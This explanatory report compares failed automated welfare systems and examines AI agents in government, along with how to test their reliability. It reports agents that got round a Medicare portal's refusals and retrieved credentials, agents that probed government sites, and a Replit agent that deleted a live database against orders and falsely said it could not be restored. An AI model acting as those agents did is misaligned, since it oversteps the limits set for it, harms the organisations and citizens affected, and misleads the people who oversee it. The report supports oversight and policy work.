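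The National Ombudsman criticised the treatment of more than 200 families in 2017, but the authority did not halt its intensive checks until 2020. The government had spent about 6.9 billion euros on redress by the end of 2025, or roughly 158,000 euros for each recognised victim, and has budgeted 11.3 billion in all. Every victim receives at least 30,000 euros, and the average after a full assessment is about 40,400. Much of the remaining money goes on clearing debts, further damages, support and administration.

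Compensation has also been slow. In March 2026 about 9,000 parents were waiting for a committee that assesses further losses, and at its pace clearing the queue would have taken another 15 years, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). The government asked them to choose faster routes, but those are behind schedule too. The foundation that handles most of the claims was completing about 300 a month but needed to complete at least 675 to finish by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*.

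The scandal also made it harder to catch fraud and error, which was the purpose of the checks. The authority restarted intensive checks only in 2025, and in phases, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026). In the meantime it was paying out some 20 billion euros a year in benefits of all kinds, and the government cannot say how much of that it loses to fraud and error. So even an official who cares only about recovering overpayments has reason to be careful about how fast to automate.

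### How speed made the damage worse

The speed of automation increased the number of people harmed before anyone corrected the mistakes, but it did not create the underlying errors. Australia's method of apportioning income dated from manual processing and produced errors for decades, and Michigan's human investigators had 44% of their findings reversed.

Robodebt went from a minister's signature to operation in about five months, which left no time to pass the law it needed. In the May 2015 budget, the government counted on 1.7 billion dollars over five years from a package of measures, mostly from Robodebt, before anyone had shown that the debts were real, so stopping the scheme would have meant finding the money elsewhere. The Royal Commission described pressure to make savings spreading down through the department's management. Staff had previously examined about 20,000 income discrepancies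 a year. By late 2016 the system was starting about that many reviews a week. If the debts had been spread evenly over the scheme's life, stopping at the start of 2017 would have spared about two thirds of the 433,000 people affected. The true share is probably higher, because the scheme started slowly.

In Michigan, a contractor recommended automation partly to change a culture in which employees were "reluctant to render a determination of fraud" because they thought it too punitive. The agency treated that reluctance as an obstacle, although the later reversals suggest that the staff were often right. Development began in 2011, two years before launch, so the project was not rushed. But the agency then removed the staff's judgement from many cases and made six years of old claims subject to the new rules at once.

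A trial would have helped only if it had tested whether the decisions were correct. When people did not reply, Robodebt recorded a debt and MiDAS recorded a fraud, so a trial that counted debts or frauds would have made both systems look successful. The agencies could instead have held back the letters and checked a random sample of decisions against weekly or fortnightly pay records. In MiDAS, 85% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong, so a sample of just 20 would have contained about 17 errors. Checking that many cases would have delayed MiDAS by weeks, whereas the last compensation came more than eight years after the agency switched off automatic fraud decisions.

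| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 433,000 with unlawful debts | 49,910 with reviewed cases | 43,753 recognised victims |
| Cost of repair per person | about 3,300 Australian dollars | about 800 US dollars | about 158,000 euros so far |
| From halt to last payment | nearly 9 years (expected) | about 8½ years | at least 7 years (target) |

The costs include refunds, and the Robodebt figure is based on the assumption that the government repaid everything it collected. The costs don't reliably show how much each person suffered, because the Dutch government chose to pay large minimum sums and Michigan did not. The delays are more comparable. The three governments had different laws and very different budgets, but each took most of a decade to correct what its system had done in two to five years, or perhaps longer in the Dutch case.

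### What would carry over to AI agents

The cause that carries over most easily to AI agents is the shift in the burden of proof. In all three cases the public body could act on a suspicion unless the citizen disproved it, and a missing reply counted against the citizen. An agency could give an AI agent the same instruction. The agent might write a clearer letter than MiDAS did and send it to a current address, so fewer people would fail to reply. But it would still penalise those who were ill, had moved abroad or could not find a payslip from four years earlier.

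The problems of removing staff checks and of keeping a person only to confirm the result would also carry over to AI agents. In Michigan, decisions involving an investigator were reversed about half as often as fully automated ones. This suggests that investigators helped, though the agency may have sent them a different kind of case. The figures also show that human involvement is not enough when the person applies the same faulty rule as the system. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, could weaken human review further.

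None of the three bodies seems to have had a working rule, set in advance, for what results would make it halt its system. Michigan could have used appeals, since a rule to pause MiDAS once judges had overturned half of the fraud findings would have stopped it early. Australia had tribunal decisions, but nobody was required to act on them. An AI agent would need such a rule at least as much, because it can process cases just as fast and its supplier may change the underlying model while it is in use.

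Averaging belongs to an older kind of software. MiDAS could not judge whether someone had meant to deceive, while an agent could read a written explanation, notice that a job had ended in March and ask the employer for weekly figures. That might have prevented many of the false accusations. But fixed rules make the same mistake every time, so their errors are easier to find and correct. When Michigan reviewed its cases, the examiners could overturn every finding that rested only on a missing reply. An agent may reach the same wrong result for a different reason in each case, and an agency could then have to reread every file to find out whom it has harmed.

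Other causes were policy choices that no software test would have caught. Robodebt divided income as its designers intended, and MiDAS imposed the fourfold penalty that Michigan law prescribed. Australian officials withheld a legal warning from the Cabinet, and Dutch officials punished small irregularities severely. An AI agent that made no errors would have carried out any of these policies more efficiently. Robodebt first needed a legal check, which the government's own lawyers had already done.

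## What have AI agents done wrong in and around government so far?

In the best-documented incidents involving AI agents and government in 2026, agents that OpenAI was training and testing looked for statistics on public websites, and in Australia they got into parts of those sites that the public cannot see. Far less is public about the agents that government bodies run themselves. As of early December 2026, no agency appears to have confirmed that its own agent harmed someone, so the main guide to such harm is still a set of invented scenarios.

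### Five families of risk

In May 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies grouped the security risks of AI agents into five categories and gave a short scenario for each. The organisations in the scenarios are imaginary, but most could easily be public offices.

- Privilege: an agent has more access than its task needs. An organisation lets an agent handle purchasing, gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and never reviews that access again. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent made the changes.
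- Design and configuration: the people who set up the system leave gaps in it. An agent sorts support requests and looks up accounts. Its owner adds an outside scheduling component without checking what that component can reach, and the system relies on permission checks from start-up. An attacker who controls the component gets into account management and then into the agents that handle billing and refunds.
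- Behaviour: an agent acts in a way its owner did not intend. A malicious employee outside the privileged IT group asks an update agent to install a security patch and, while it is there, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs.
- Structure: agents that depend on one another spread a fault. A small flaw makes several agents hand unclear subtasks back and forth until the system slows down. Some then produce false outputs, which others accept as true.
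- Accountability: nobody can trace an error to its cause. Several agents together approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each did a small part and the logs are scattered, so the organisation cannot explain what happened.

The last scenario would be a legal problem for a benefits office even if no money went missing. The other four involve an attacker or a bad outside tool, as you would expect from security agencies, but in most of the incidents made public in 2026 an agent with an ordinary task took a step that nobody had approved. The guidance recommends phased deployment partly for this reason. It calls one form of the problem specification gaming, in which the agent achieves the stated goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, an agent told to keep a system running as much as possible might switch off security updates to avoid restarts.

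A minor real case came up in August 2026. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) described a news report about an agent that booked gym classes for its user. The agent made changes in the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the agent could not undo it.

The other customer lost a place in the queue for an exercise class. On a waiting list for surgery or social housing, the same act would set back someone who had waited for months and might never learn why. The agent belonged to a customer, not the gym. Members of the public can use their own agents to book driving tests or clinic appointments, so this kind of failure can affect a public body that hasn't adopted any agents.

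### The Medicare statistics portal

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the safeguards in its public products. One task was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in the Australian state of Victoria. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), an agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. When the portal refused some of its requests, the agent found a way around the refusal. Published accounts date this to both 18 and 19 June because it happened early on 19 June in Australia, when it was still 18 June in the United States.

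Once inside, the agent ran commands, wrote files, and retrieved internal files, aggregate statistics and credentials (the passwords or keys that open a system). IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) reports this list from OpenAI's public statement, and the company's finding that the agent did not access individual patient records. OpenAI's first email to Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, had said there was no evidence that the model accessed credentials. A security team needs to know immediately if someone else has obtained credentials, because it has to replace them.

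Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. That seems a fair description of the harm, which was small mainly because the portal was separate from the main Medicare system and held no patient records. The agent would have acted the same way whatever the server contained, and the incident would have been far more serious if the server had processed claims.

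The emails and text messages that the government later tabled in parliament make it possible to divide up the delay.

| Stage | Date | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent enters the portal | 19 June | – |
| OpenAI has recorded the incident internally | 12 August | 54 days after the entry |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia | 10 September | 29 days after recording it |
| Security staff open the email | 11 September | almost 36 hours after the email |
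| Staff confirm the vulnerability | 15 September | 5 days after the email |
| Prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 days after the email |

During the longest stage, apparently nobody knew about the incident. OpenAI found it only because it began reviewing old test runs after a more serious break-in in July, when its agents got into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. It said it spent the next 29 days "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It then wrote to an inbox for security tips from the public, which Services Australia's staff checked once a day.

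For almost three months, anyone else who found the same weakness could have exploited it. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, has said that vulnerabilities used to be exploited about two and a half years after they were detected, and that this now takes about ten hours, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. If he is right, even the day and a half in the inbox left enough time for an attack.

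In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response. It says it has since cut off live internet access in the research environments concerned, and that its current monitoring would have detected the activity and called in staff.

### Other public websites

Marles at first described the agents' visits to three other Australian sites as "entirely normal". A few days later, OpenAI gave a fuller and less reassuring account of two of them. At the Victorian Department of Health, agents found an exposed access key and used it to retrieve report settings and aggregate survey results. OpenAI could not say whether these were meant to be public. At the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, an agent using a public mapping tool received configuration details and operational logs. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, agents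 tried and failed to get past access controls, and the material they downloaded seems to have been public.

Another case became public on 2 October. An OpenAI model had obtained non-public summary fire statistics from the New South Wales National Parks and Wildlife Service, according to ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026). State officials believe this also happened in June, but they did not learn of it until 1 October.

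The American incidents were milder. OpenAI's models took public information from the Census Bureau and from two websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets. Huamani and Burke (2026) report in *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* that OpenAI found no use of SEC credentials, no access to non-public information and no changes to SEC data. The agents still behaved oddly. One used login details it had found online to reach the Census data, although the data was public, and others posted SEC information on an online forum, according to the Hindustan Times. OpenAI also told Chicago's city government that its technology had taken public information from a municipal website.

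Transluce, an independent AI research lab, found some of the incidents that OpenAI had not found itself by searching public web archives for traces left by agents. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site on 17 June, including one crude, failed attempt to get past the site's normal filters. The requests match a question in a published test of web research, about which of four states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of pupils reported as victims of racial harassment. More than 10,000 of the requests carried a label that points to OpenAI, which said in September that it was still investigating. Transluce told the department on 25 September, 100 days after the event, and the department found no effect on its website or databases.

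The lab also found 899 requests to Library and Archives Canada in May and June, apparently in search of divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of them were attempted attacks, and all seem to have failed. Cable and colleagues do not confidently attribute these to OpenAI. In the United States, agents probed the sites of the White House, several federal departments, and agencies in five states, sometimes in breach of the sites' rules. Transluce found no case in this data of an agent reaching information that was not already public.

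In every case where the agent's task is known, the task was harmless. OpenAI said its models often go to government sites because these are authoritative sources, according to MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity*. The company first treated the Hugging Face break-in as a security problem, but now attributes it to "models resorting to misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks" in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*. This matters for agencies that want their own agents, because an agent in a benefits office that cannot find a figure may come across an employee's password in a shared folder. It would also already be behind the defences that stopped some of the outside agents.

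There are good reasons not to read too much into these events. The agent in the Medicare portal ran on an experimental model without the usual safeguards, and such conduct was very rare relative to the amount of testing. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, and by 25 September the company had notified dozens of organisations. Even if each had experienced 100 incidents, fewer than one run in 100,000 would have gone wrong in this way. But the review was unfinished, and developers run so many agents that even rare misconduct affects real offices. Metz, Stone and Bleiberg report in *OpenAI's models accessed US govt websites including US census and SEC data* that AI companies have largely been unaware of these actions while they were happening.

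### AI inside public bodies

The best-known failure inside a public body involved a language model but no agent. In March 2025 an engineer from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting team, wrote a tool to find contracts that the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) could cancel. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, obtained the code and published its findings that June. The tool gave a general-purpose language model only about the first 2,500 words of each contract and asked whether the VA could do without the contract. It flagged more than 2,000 contracts.

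The model also got the contracts' values badly wrong, listing more than 1,000 of them at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. Those entries add up to more than $34 billion in apparent spending, most of which probably didn't exist. The engineer, Sahil Lavingia, told ProPublica that he would never recommend that anyone run his code and simply act on its output.

The VA said that its staff reviewed contracts before cancelling them. ProPublica found that the VA had cancelled at least two dozen of the contracts the tool flagged, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. The reporting does not establish that the VA cancelled them because of the tool, or that any patient suffered. The tool was an assistant, as was ChatGPT when officials used it to help justify ending humanities grants. An agent with write access to the contract system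 could have sent the termination notices itself.

In two Australian cases, a person passed on text that a model had helped to write, and a careful reader could have stopped it. A child protection worker in Victoria used ChatGPT while drafting a report. The state's information commissioner found that the department had breached privacy by not taking reasonable steps to keep personal information accurate or prevent its unauthorised disclosure, according to the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. In the other case, the consultancy Deloitte wrote a 439,000-dollar report on welfare compliance for a federal department, and academics found that it cited works that did not exist. The database's *Government of Australia* records that Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, corrected the report and refunded part of the fee.

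### Why so few failures are public

One explanation for the lack of confirmed cases is that agencies have had little time for failures to occur, since few of the US executives surveyed in March 2026 said their agencies had got as far as implementing agents. Many uses also carry little risk. The AOFM, which manages the Australian government's debt, describes its AI use as limited and low-risk, and says its performance measures are therefore basic. That is reasonable for a small office with few uses, but an office that measures little will also find few failures.

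Another explanation is that reporting duties are weak. Companies in Australia can currently choose whether to disclose a break-in by one of their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. On 16 September, OpenAI published a voluntary scheme, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, with six reports of unexpected or worrying conduct. Because the scheme is voluntary, OpenAI can choose what to count. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, complained in a letter to OpenAI that the company had not said how often its internal models had acted outside their authorised limits in the past year, or how many of those events it had disclosed to anyone.

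Public bodies also have reporting duties, but these mostly concern personal data. Privacy law may require a report if an agent emails a medical file to a stranger, but if it stops the wrong person's benefit, no information has leaked, and the mistake may appear only as a successful appeal. Even reports required by law can be late. Auditors found that Services Australia had notified the privacy regulator of 165 data breaches over seven years, 117 of them at least 50 days after learning about them, according to iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure*. Most of its reports therefore took longer than the 29 days that angered the Australian government in OpenAI's case, although OpenAI was reporting to a different body.

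Agencies may also fail to notice what an agent has done. Services Australia, the New South Wales government and the city of Chicago all learned from OpenAI about the outside agents. An internal agent's mistake would be even harder to spot, because it would come from an authorised account and might look like a clerk's typing error.

The lack of confirmed cases is decent evidence that agencies' own agents have not caused widespread harm, but almost no evidence against a handful of harmful failures. Suppose each such failure has a one-in-five chance of becoming public within a year. The chance of hearing about none of them would be about 51% if there had been three (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), about 11% if there had been ten, and about 0.1% if there had been 30. The one-in-five figure is a guess, and failures at the same agency might come to light together.

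Australia plans to improve the evidence by making companies report harm caused by AI. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review into the Medicare incident, including mandatory reporting of breaches and other AI harms within a fixed time. It expects to introduce legislation in 2027, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have told parliament that they would welcome compulsory reporting of break-ins by their agents. The published descriptions of the plan focus on AI companies, and it is not clear whether a government agency, as a customer of one, would have to report that its own agent had stopped the wrong payments.

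### The Replit deletion and a public register

A commercial case from July 2025 better shows what an agent can do with legitimate access. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, spent several days building an application with an agent from Replit and described it in public posts. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the application's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and almost as many companies.

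The agent then made recovery harder by writing that the deletion could not be reversed. Lemkin tried the restore function and it worked. He also complained that the agent had earlier filled a database with about 4,000 fictional people, despite repeated instructions not to invent data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company would automatically separate test databases from live ones and was working on a mode that would let users plan changes without the agent carrying them out.

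The damage was slight because Lemkin was experimenting and got his data back. Deleting a land register could do more harm because an entry can itself decide who owns a house. In England and Wales, a buyer of registered land does not become the legal owner until the register records the sale, and the order of applications can settle which of two competing claims wins. If a land registry processed 500 changes an hour and an agent deleted the register six hours after opening, restoring the previous night's backup would leave 3,000 changes missing. Staff would have to reconstruct them in the right order from applications and emails, which would delay sales and mortgages. A registry that copied every change to a second system as it happened might lose only minutes of work, if the agent could not delete the copy too.

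False entries could do more lasting harm than missing ones because an invented owner looks real until somebody tries to sell the house, whereas everyone notices an empty register. If the agent had been adding false entries for weeks, the backups would contain them too, so restoring one would not help. A false message that recovery was impossible could also lead officials to start rebuilding the register by hand, adding new mistakes even though they had a good backup.

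A well-run registry would probably never let an agent delete live records. Lemkin told the agent to make no changes, but his order was only text for the model to take into account, and the agent still had permission to delete. A registry can give the agent a copy of the register to work on and no write access to the live one. Replit introduced much the same separation after the deletion.

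## How reliable must an agent be, and can testing show it?

A land registry can rule out some failures by withholding a permission from its agent, but an agent that handles changes of circumstances may need the power to change a payment. For actions like this, the office has to decide how many serious mistakes it could accept, then find out whether the agent makes fewer. Testing can show whether it does for moderately rare failures, at some expense, but not for extremely rare failures or for cases unlike those in the test.

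### From a failure rate to people harmed

Expected harm is the number of cases multiplied by the failure rate and by the severity of each failure. Even an agent that wrongly stops payments in only one case in 10,000 would cut off 100 people a year if it handled a million cases. If each of them lost $1,500 a month for six months, the office would withhold $900,000 in total.

The office can also work backwards from the harm it would accept. A limit of ten wrongly stopped payments across a million cases requires a failure rate of no more than one in 100,000. A town with 10,000 cases a year could meet the same limit of ten at a rate of one in 1,000, but each claimant there would face 100 times the risk, so it makes sense to limit the risk to each person as well as the total.

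Staff make mistakes too, and *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* recommends comparing an agent with the existing human process. If caseworkers wrongly stop five payments in 10,000, an agent that wrongly stops one in 10,000 would make 400 fewer of these errors per million cases. The comparison is fair only if the office has measured its staff's errors on the same kind of case, and if the agent's errors are no more severe and no harder to correct.

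Expected harm is an average, so it doesn't show whether people are harmed gradually or all at once. An agent that harms 100 people a year, one at a time, has the same expected harm as an agent with a one-in-100 chance each year of harming 10,000 people at once. An appeals team could handle 100 mistakes spread over a year, but not 10,000 stopped payments in a week. A daily limit on how many payments the agent can stop would reduce the risk of mass harm even if the failure rate stayed the same.

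### How errors add up over a long task

If a case needs 50 steps and any wrong step spoils it, a small failure rate per step becomes a large one per case. If steps fail independently, an agent with 99% accuracy per step has a 0.99 to the power 50, or about 61%, chance of getting all 50 right, so it would spoil nearly four cases in ten. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would complete about 95% of cases correctly. To fail in only one case in 10,000, it could get about one step in 500,000 wrong.

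Steps are rarely independent, though. An agent may notice that a postcode does not match the town and look again. If it corrects nine in ten of its own errors, a success rate of 99% per step effectively becomes 99.9%, and the share of completed cases rises from 61% to 95%. Kirgis (2025) presented an analysis of 2,184 records of agents at work, in which agents were nearly twice as likely to succeed when they could double-check a possible answer. Part of that difference may be because tasks with checkable answers are easier in other ways.

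Agents also fail repeatedly at the same tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, covers an agent running GPT-5 on software tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours. In six attempts at each task, the agent succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had been an independent coin toss, the agent would have succeeded all six times on fewer than 2% of the tasks.

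Having a second agent check the first helps less if both make the same mistakes. If each misreads 1% of tenancy agreements and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on one agreement in 10,000. If the second is a copy of the same model and misreads the same clauses, both may be wrong on as many as one in 100. But when an agent always gets a certain kind of case wrong, testers can identify that kind and send it to staff.

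### The rule of three

Suppose an agent handles *n* test cases without a single failure. If its true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*. The tester wants the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%, because at any higher rate a clean run would be an even less likely piece of luck:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

If an agent completes *n* trials without a failure, the tester can be 95% confident that its failure rate *p* is no higher than about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. To show with the same confidence that the failure rate is no higher than one in 10,000, the tester needs about 30,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the tester needs about 47,000 in total, and if two fail, about 63,000.

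The table applies the rule to a benefits agent that handles a million cases a year. The limits are invented.

| Failure | Most the office would accept a year | Highest failure rate | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter goes out a week late | 10,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |
| Payment stops wrongly | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| Medical file goes to a stranger | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |

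If a caseworker needs ten minutes to check each result, checking 30,000 trials takes 5,000 hours, or about three years of one person's work, and checking 300,000 takes about 30 years. Running the agent also takes time. METR's usual set of about 1,000 runs should take a day, but in practice it takes at least one or two weeks because the software breaks or the tasks need fixing. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports that a single benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) could take weeks if the tasks ran one after another.

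It takes far fewer test cases to show that a system is unreliable than to show that it is reliable. A sample of 20 cases would have been enough to expose MiDAS. An office with little time can at least run a small test and, if it finds no errors, keep testing the system before deploying it.

Aviation shows the limits of testing. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion flight hours without such an error, or about 340 years of continuous flight by 1,000 aircraft.

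Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about life-critical software in 1993. They also argued that engineers could not avoid the problem by having separate teams write several versions of a program and taking the majority result. Experiments had shown that separate teams make related mistakes, and proving that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the method was meant to save. The same year, Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini concluded that, without other evidence, a program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has only about an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. They did not think evidence of careful development could close the gap between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

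A benefits agent does not need to be as safe as an airliner, and a well-funded test could show a failure rate as low as one in 10,000. The aviation argument does apply to a failure that an office could not accept even once, such as losing a land register. No practical number of trials could show that an agent with permission to delete the register never will, so the registry should deny it that permission rather than rely on testing.

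### What researchers have measured

The best-known measure of agents' ability is METR's time horizon. METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of its test tasks, then fits a curve relating an agent's chance of success to that time. The 50% time horizon is the task length, measured in human working time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Both describe the difficulty of the task, not how long an agent can safely work alone.

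The horizons have grown quickly. According to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), the model behind the original ChatGPT could complete tasks that take a person about 30 seconds, and GPT-5 reached about three hours in August 2025. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length was doubling every 3.6 months.

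A public body would need to know the time horizon at 99.99% success, but METR does not publish one even for 99%. METR explains that the estimate would need many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones would distort the result. It expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend to those at 50% and 80%. That trend is encouraging, but an office cannot tell from it how long a task agents can now complete that reliably.

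The published figures are also imprecise for the newest models, because those models solve most of the tasks. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at 12 hours, and Lee notes that the plausible range runs from five hours to 66. When METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the results for recent models fell by up to 20%. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

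Models did less well on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Deciding whether a claimant had a reasonable excuse for missing an appointment may be more like these tasks than like fixing a program.

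Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for the AI hardly changed between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. If the same holds outside software, the length of a case is a poor guide to whether an agent will get it right. An agent with a time horizon of days may then still get benefits cases wrong, even though most of them are short.

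Real work is harder than the tests. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the success rate of the company's agents on internal research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. Success also varied with the kind of work, at 79% for monitoring a model's training but 25% for writing the code that runs models for users. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents reach 80% success on real tasks of only about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. On METR's tests, one model had already reached 80% success on four-hour tasks early in 2026.

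Naam's figure for OpenAI includes an adjustment for ambiguous or impossible requests, and AI research is much harder than most office work, so the size of the gap at a benefits office could be quite different. Still, OpenAI's breakdown suggests that an office should test address changes, rent reassessments and suspensions separately, because an average across all three could hide a very poor result on one.

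### Reliability as distinct from ability

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University tried to measure reliability directly. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research questions that require browsing the web and working with files. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk, where the agent issues refunds and changes bookings. The researchers ran every task five times, reworded the instructions in five ways, made the agent's tools fail at random, changed the format of the data, and asked the agent afterwards how confident it was.

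When an agent runs the same task several times, testers can score whether it succeeds at least once or whether it succeeds every time. With five independent runs at 80% each, an agent would succeed at least once on 99.97% of tasks but every time on only 33%. A software developer who can try again may care about the higher figure. But a claimant has only one case, and an office with many similar claimants needs the agent to get it right every time.

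Rabanser and colleagues score consistency by doubling the share of runs that succeed, subtracting one and squaring the result. Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and four out of five give 0.36. Five failures also give 1, because an agent that always fails is perfectly consistent. The score is therefore useful only alongside the success rate.

The study's main conclusion is that two years of fast progress in ability brought only small gains in reliability. The newest models it covers, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA and only slightly more reliable on τ-bench, according to Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because a larger model can find more ways to do the same task.

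Whether the improvement is "small" depends partly on how one reads the scale. The overall score averages consistency, resistance to disturbances and how well an agent predicts its own failures. It ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 across the 15 agents. That is a modest rise, but the best agent's shortfall from a perfect score, 0.13, is less than half the worst agent's 0.31. The study includes no models from GPT-6 Astra onward. It also used only one set of supporting software for each benchmark, so agents with better software might score higher.

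Some of the detailed results matter more to a benefits office than the overall score:

- When the researchers reworded the instructions, the top-ranked agent succeeded only about 84% as often. Claimants word things in every possible way, and "I'm staying at my sister's for now" may or may not be a change of address.
- The agents were poor at recognising their own failures. Given one task that an agent completed and one that it failed, the best agents were more confident about the completed one about 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. An office that lets the agent decide which cases to pass to staff would miss many of its errors.
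- Even the most compliant agent broke a rule in about 1% of tasks. The most common breach on τ-bench was a wrong charge or refund. Most breaches were not severe, but one in 100 would mean 10,000 breaches in a million cases.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a rare disaster. They calculate it separately as the chance of a breach multiplied by its severity, much like expected harm. An AI model judged the breaches, and the scale gives a severe breach only four times the weight of a minor one. An office would probably want a much wider scale, since a wrongful suspension that ends in eviction is far more than four times as bad as a typing error in an address.

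Rabanser and colleagues argue that capability alone does not make current models reliable. An agent that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent, but no current model comes close to that. Two agents that both succeed on 90% of tasks can differ greatly in usefulness, because staff can plan around an agent that always fails on foreign tenancy agreements but not around one that fails unpredictably. The study adds that an agent that fails unpredictably on one task in ten may make a good assistant, since a person reviews its work, and still be unfit to act alone.

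### Do existing benchmarks resemble public work?

τ-bench is closer to a benefits office than most tests, because its agents check identities and move money under written rules. But only 26 of its 50 airline tasks were usable, since other researchers had found errors in the remaining 24. Even a perfect score on 26 tasks would bound the failure rate at only about 11%. Repeating each task five times would not help much, because the repeats are not new cases.

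*Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* searched more than 1,300 papers for a benchmark that a public body could rely on, meaning one that tested connected steps of a process, used realistic tasks, covered work that occurs in the public sector, and reported both cost and fairness. No benchmark met all of these criteria. Only 1.9% reported any measure of fairness, meaning a comparison of how the agent treated different groups, and 20.7% reported cost. Eight benchmarks tested whole public-sector processes, in areas such as court administration, climate finance and logistics, but the paper does not name benefits among those areas.

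An AI model did most of the sorting, and its labels did not always match those of the human experts who checked a sample. It applied a looser standard than the experts did for what counted as a whole process, and a stricter one for what counted as public-sector work. The true number of relevant benchmarks could therefore be higher or lower than eight, though it is clearly very small.

Testing the whole process matters because errors can occur in the steps before or after a decision. According to the paper, reviews of the Dutch and Michigan cases often attribute the failures to too much attention to the decision and too little to the steps around it. A test of whether MiDAS applied its fraud rule correctly would have missed that it sent questionnaires to accounts people no longer used.

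An office can use a poor score on a general benchmark to reject a product, because an agent that cannot fill in a form correctly in a simulated office will not do so in a real one. A good score is much weaker evidence that the product will work. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* lists several ways METR's tasks differ from ordinary work, all of which METR acknowledges. In those tasks, software can score every answer, no other agents are involved, and few tasks penalize mistakes. A programming agent that breaks something can usually try again, but a benefits agent cannot retrieve a letter it sent to the wrong address.

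### What more trials cannot fix

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are a random sample of the cases the agent will meet in use. Suppose the test left out a kind of case that makes up 2% of real cases, such as claims from people who live on boats, and the agent gets 5% of those wrong. It would then fail in one case in 1,000 overall, ten times the rate that 30,000 clean trials appeared to rule out. The mix of cases also changes over time, for example when a large employer closes or Parliament rewrites a benefit rule. Rabanser and colleagues therefore recommend repeating tests at regular intervals.

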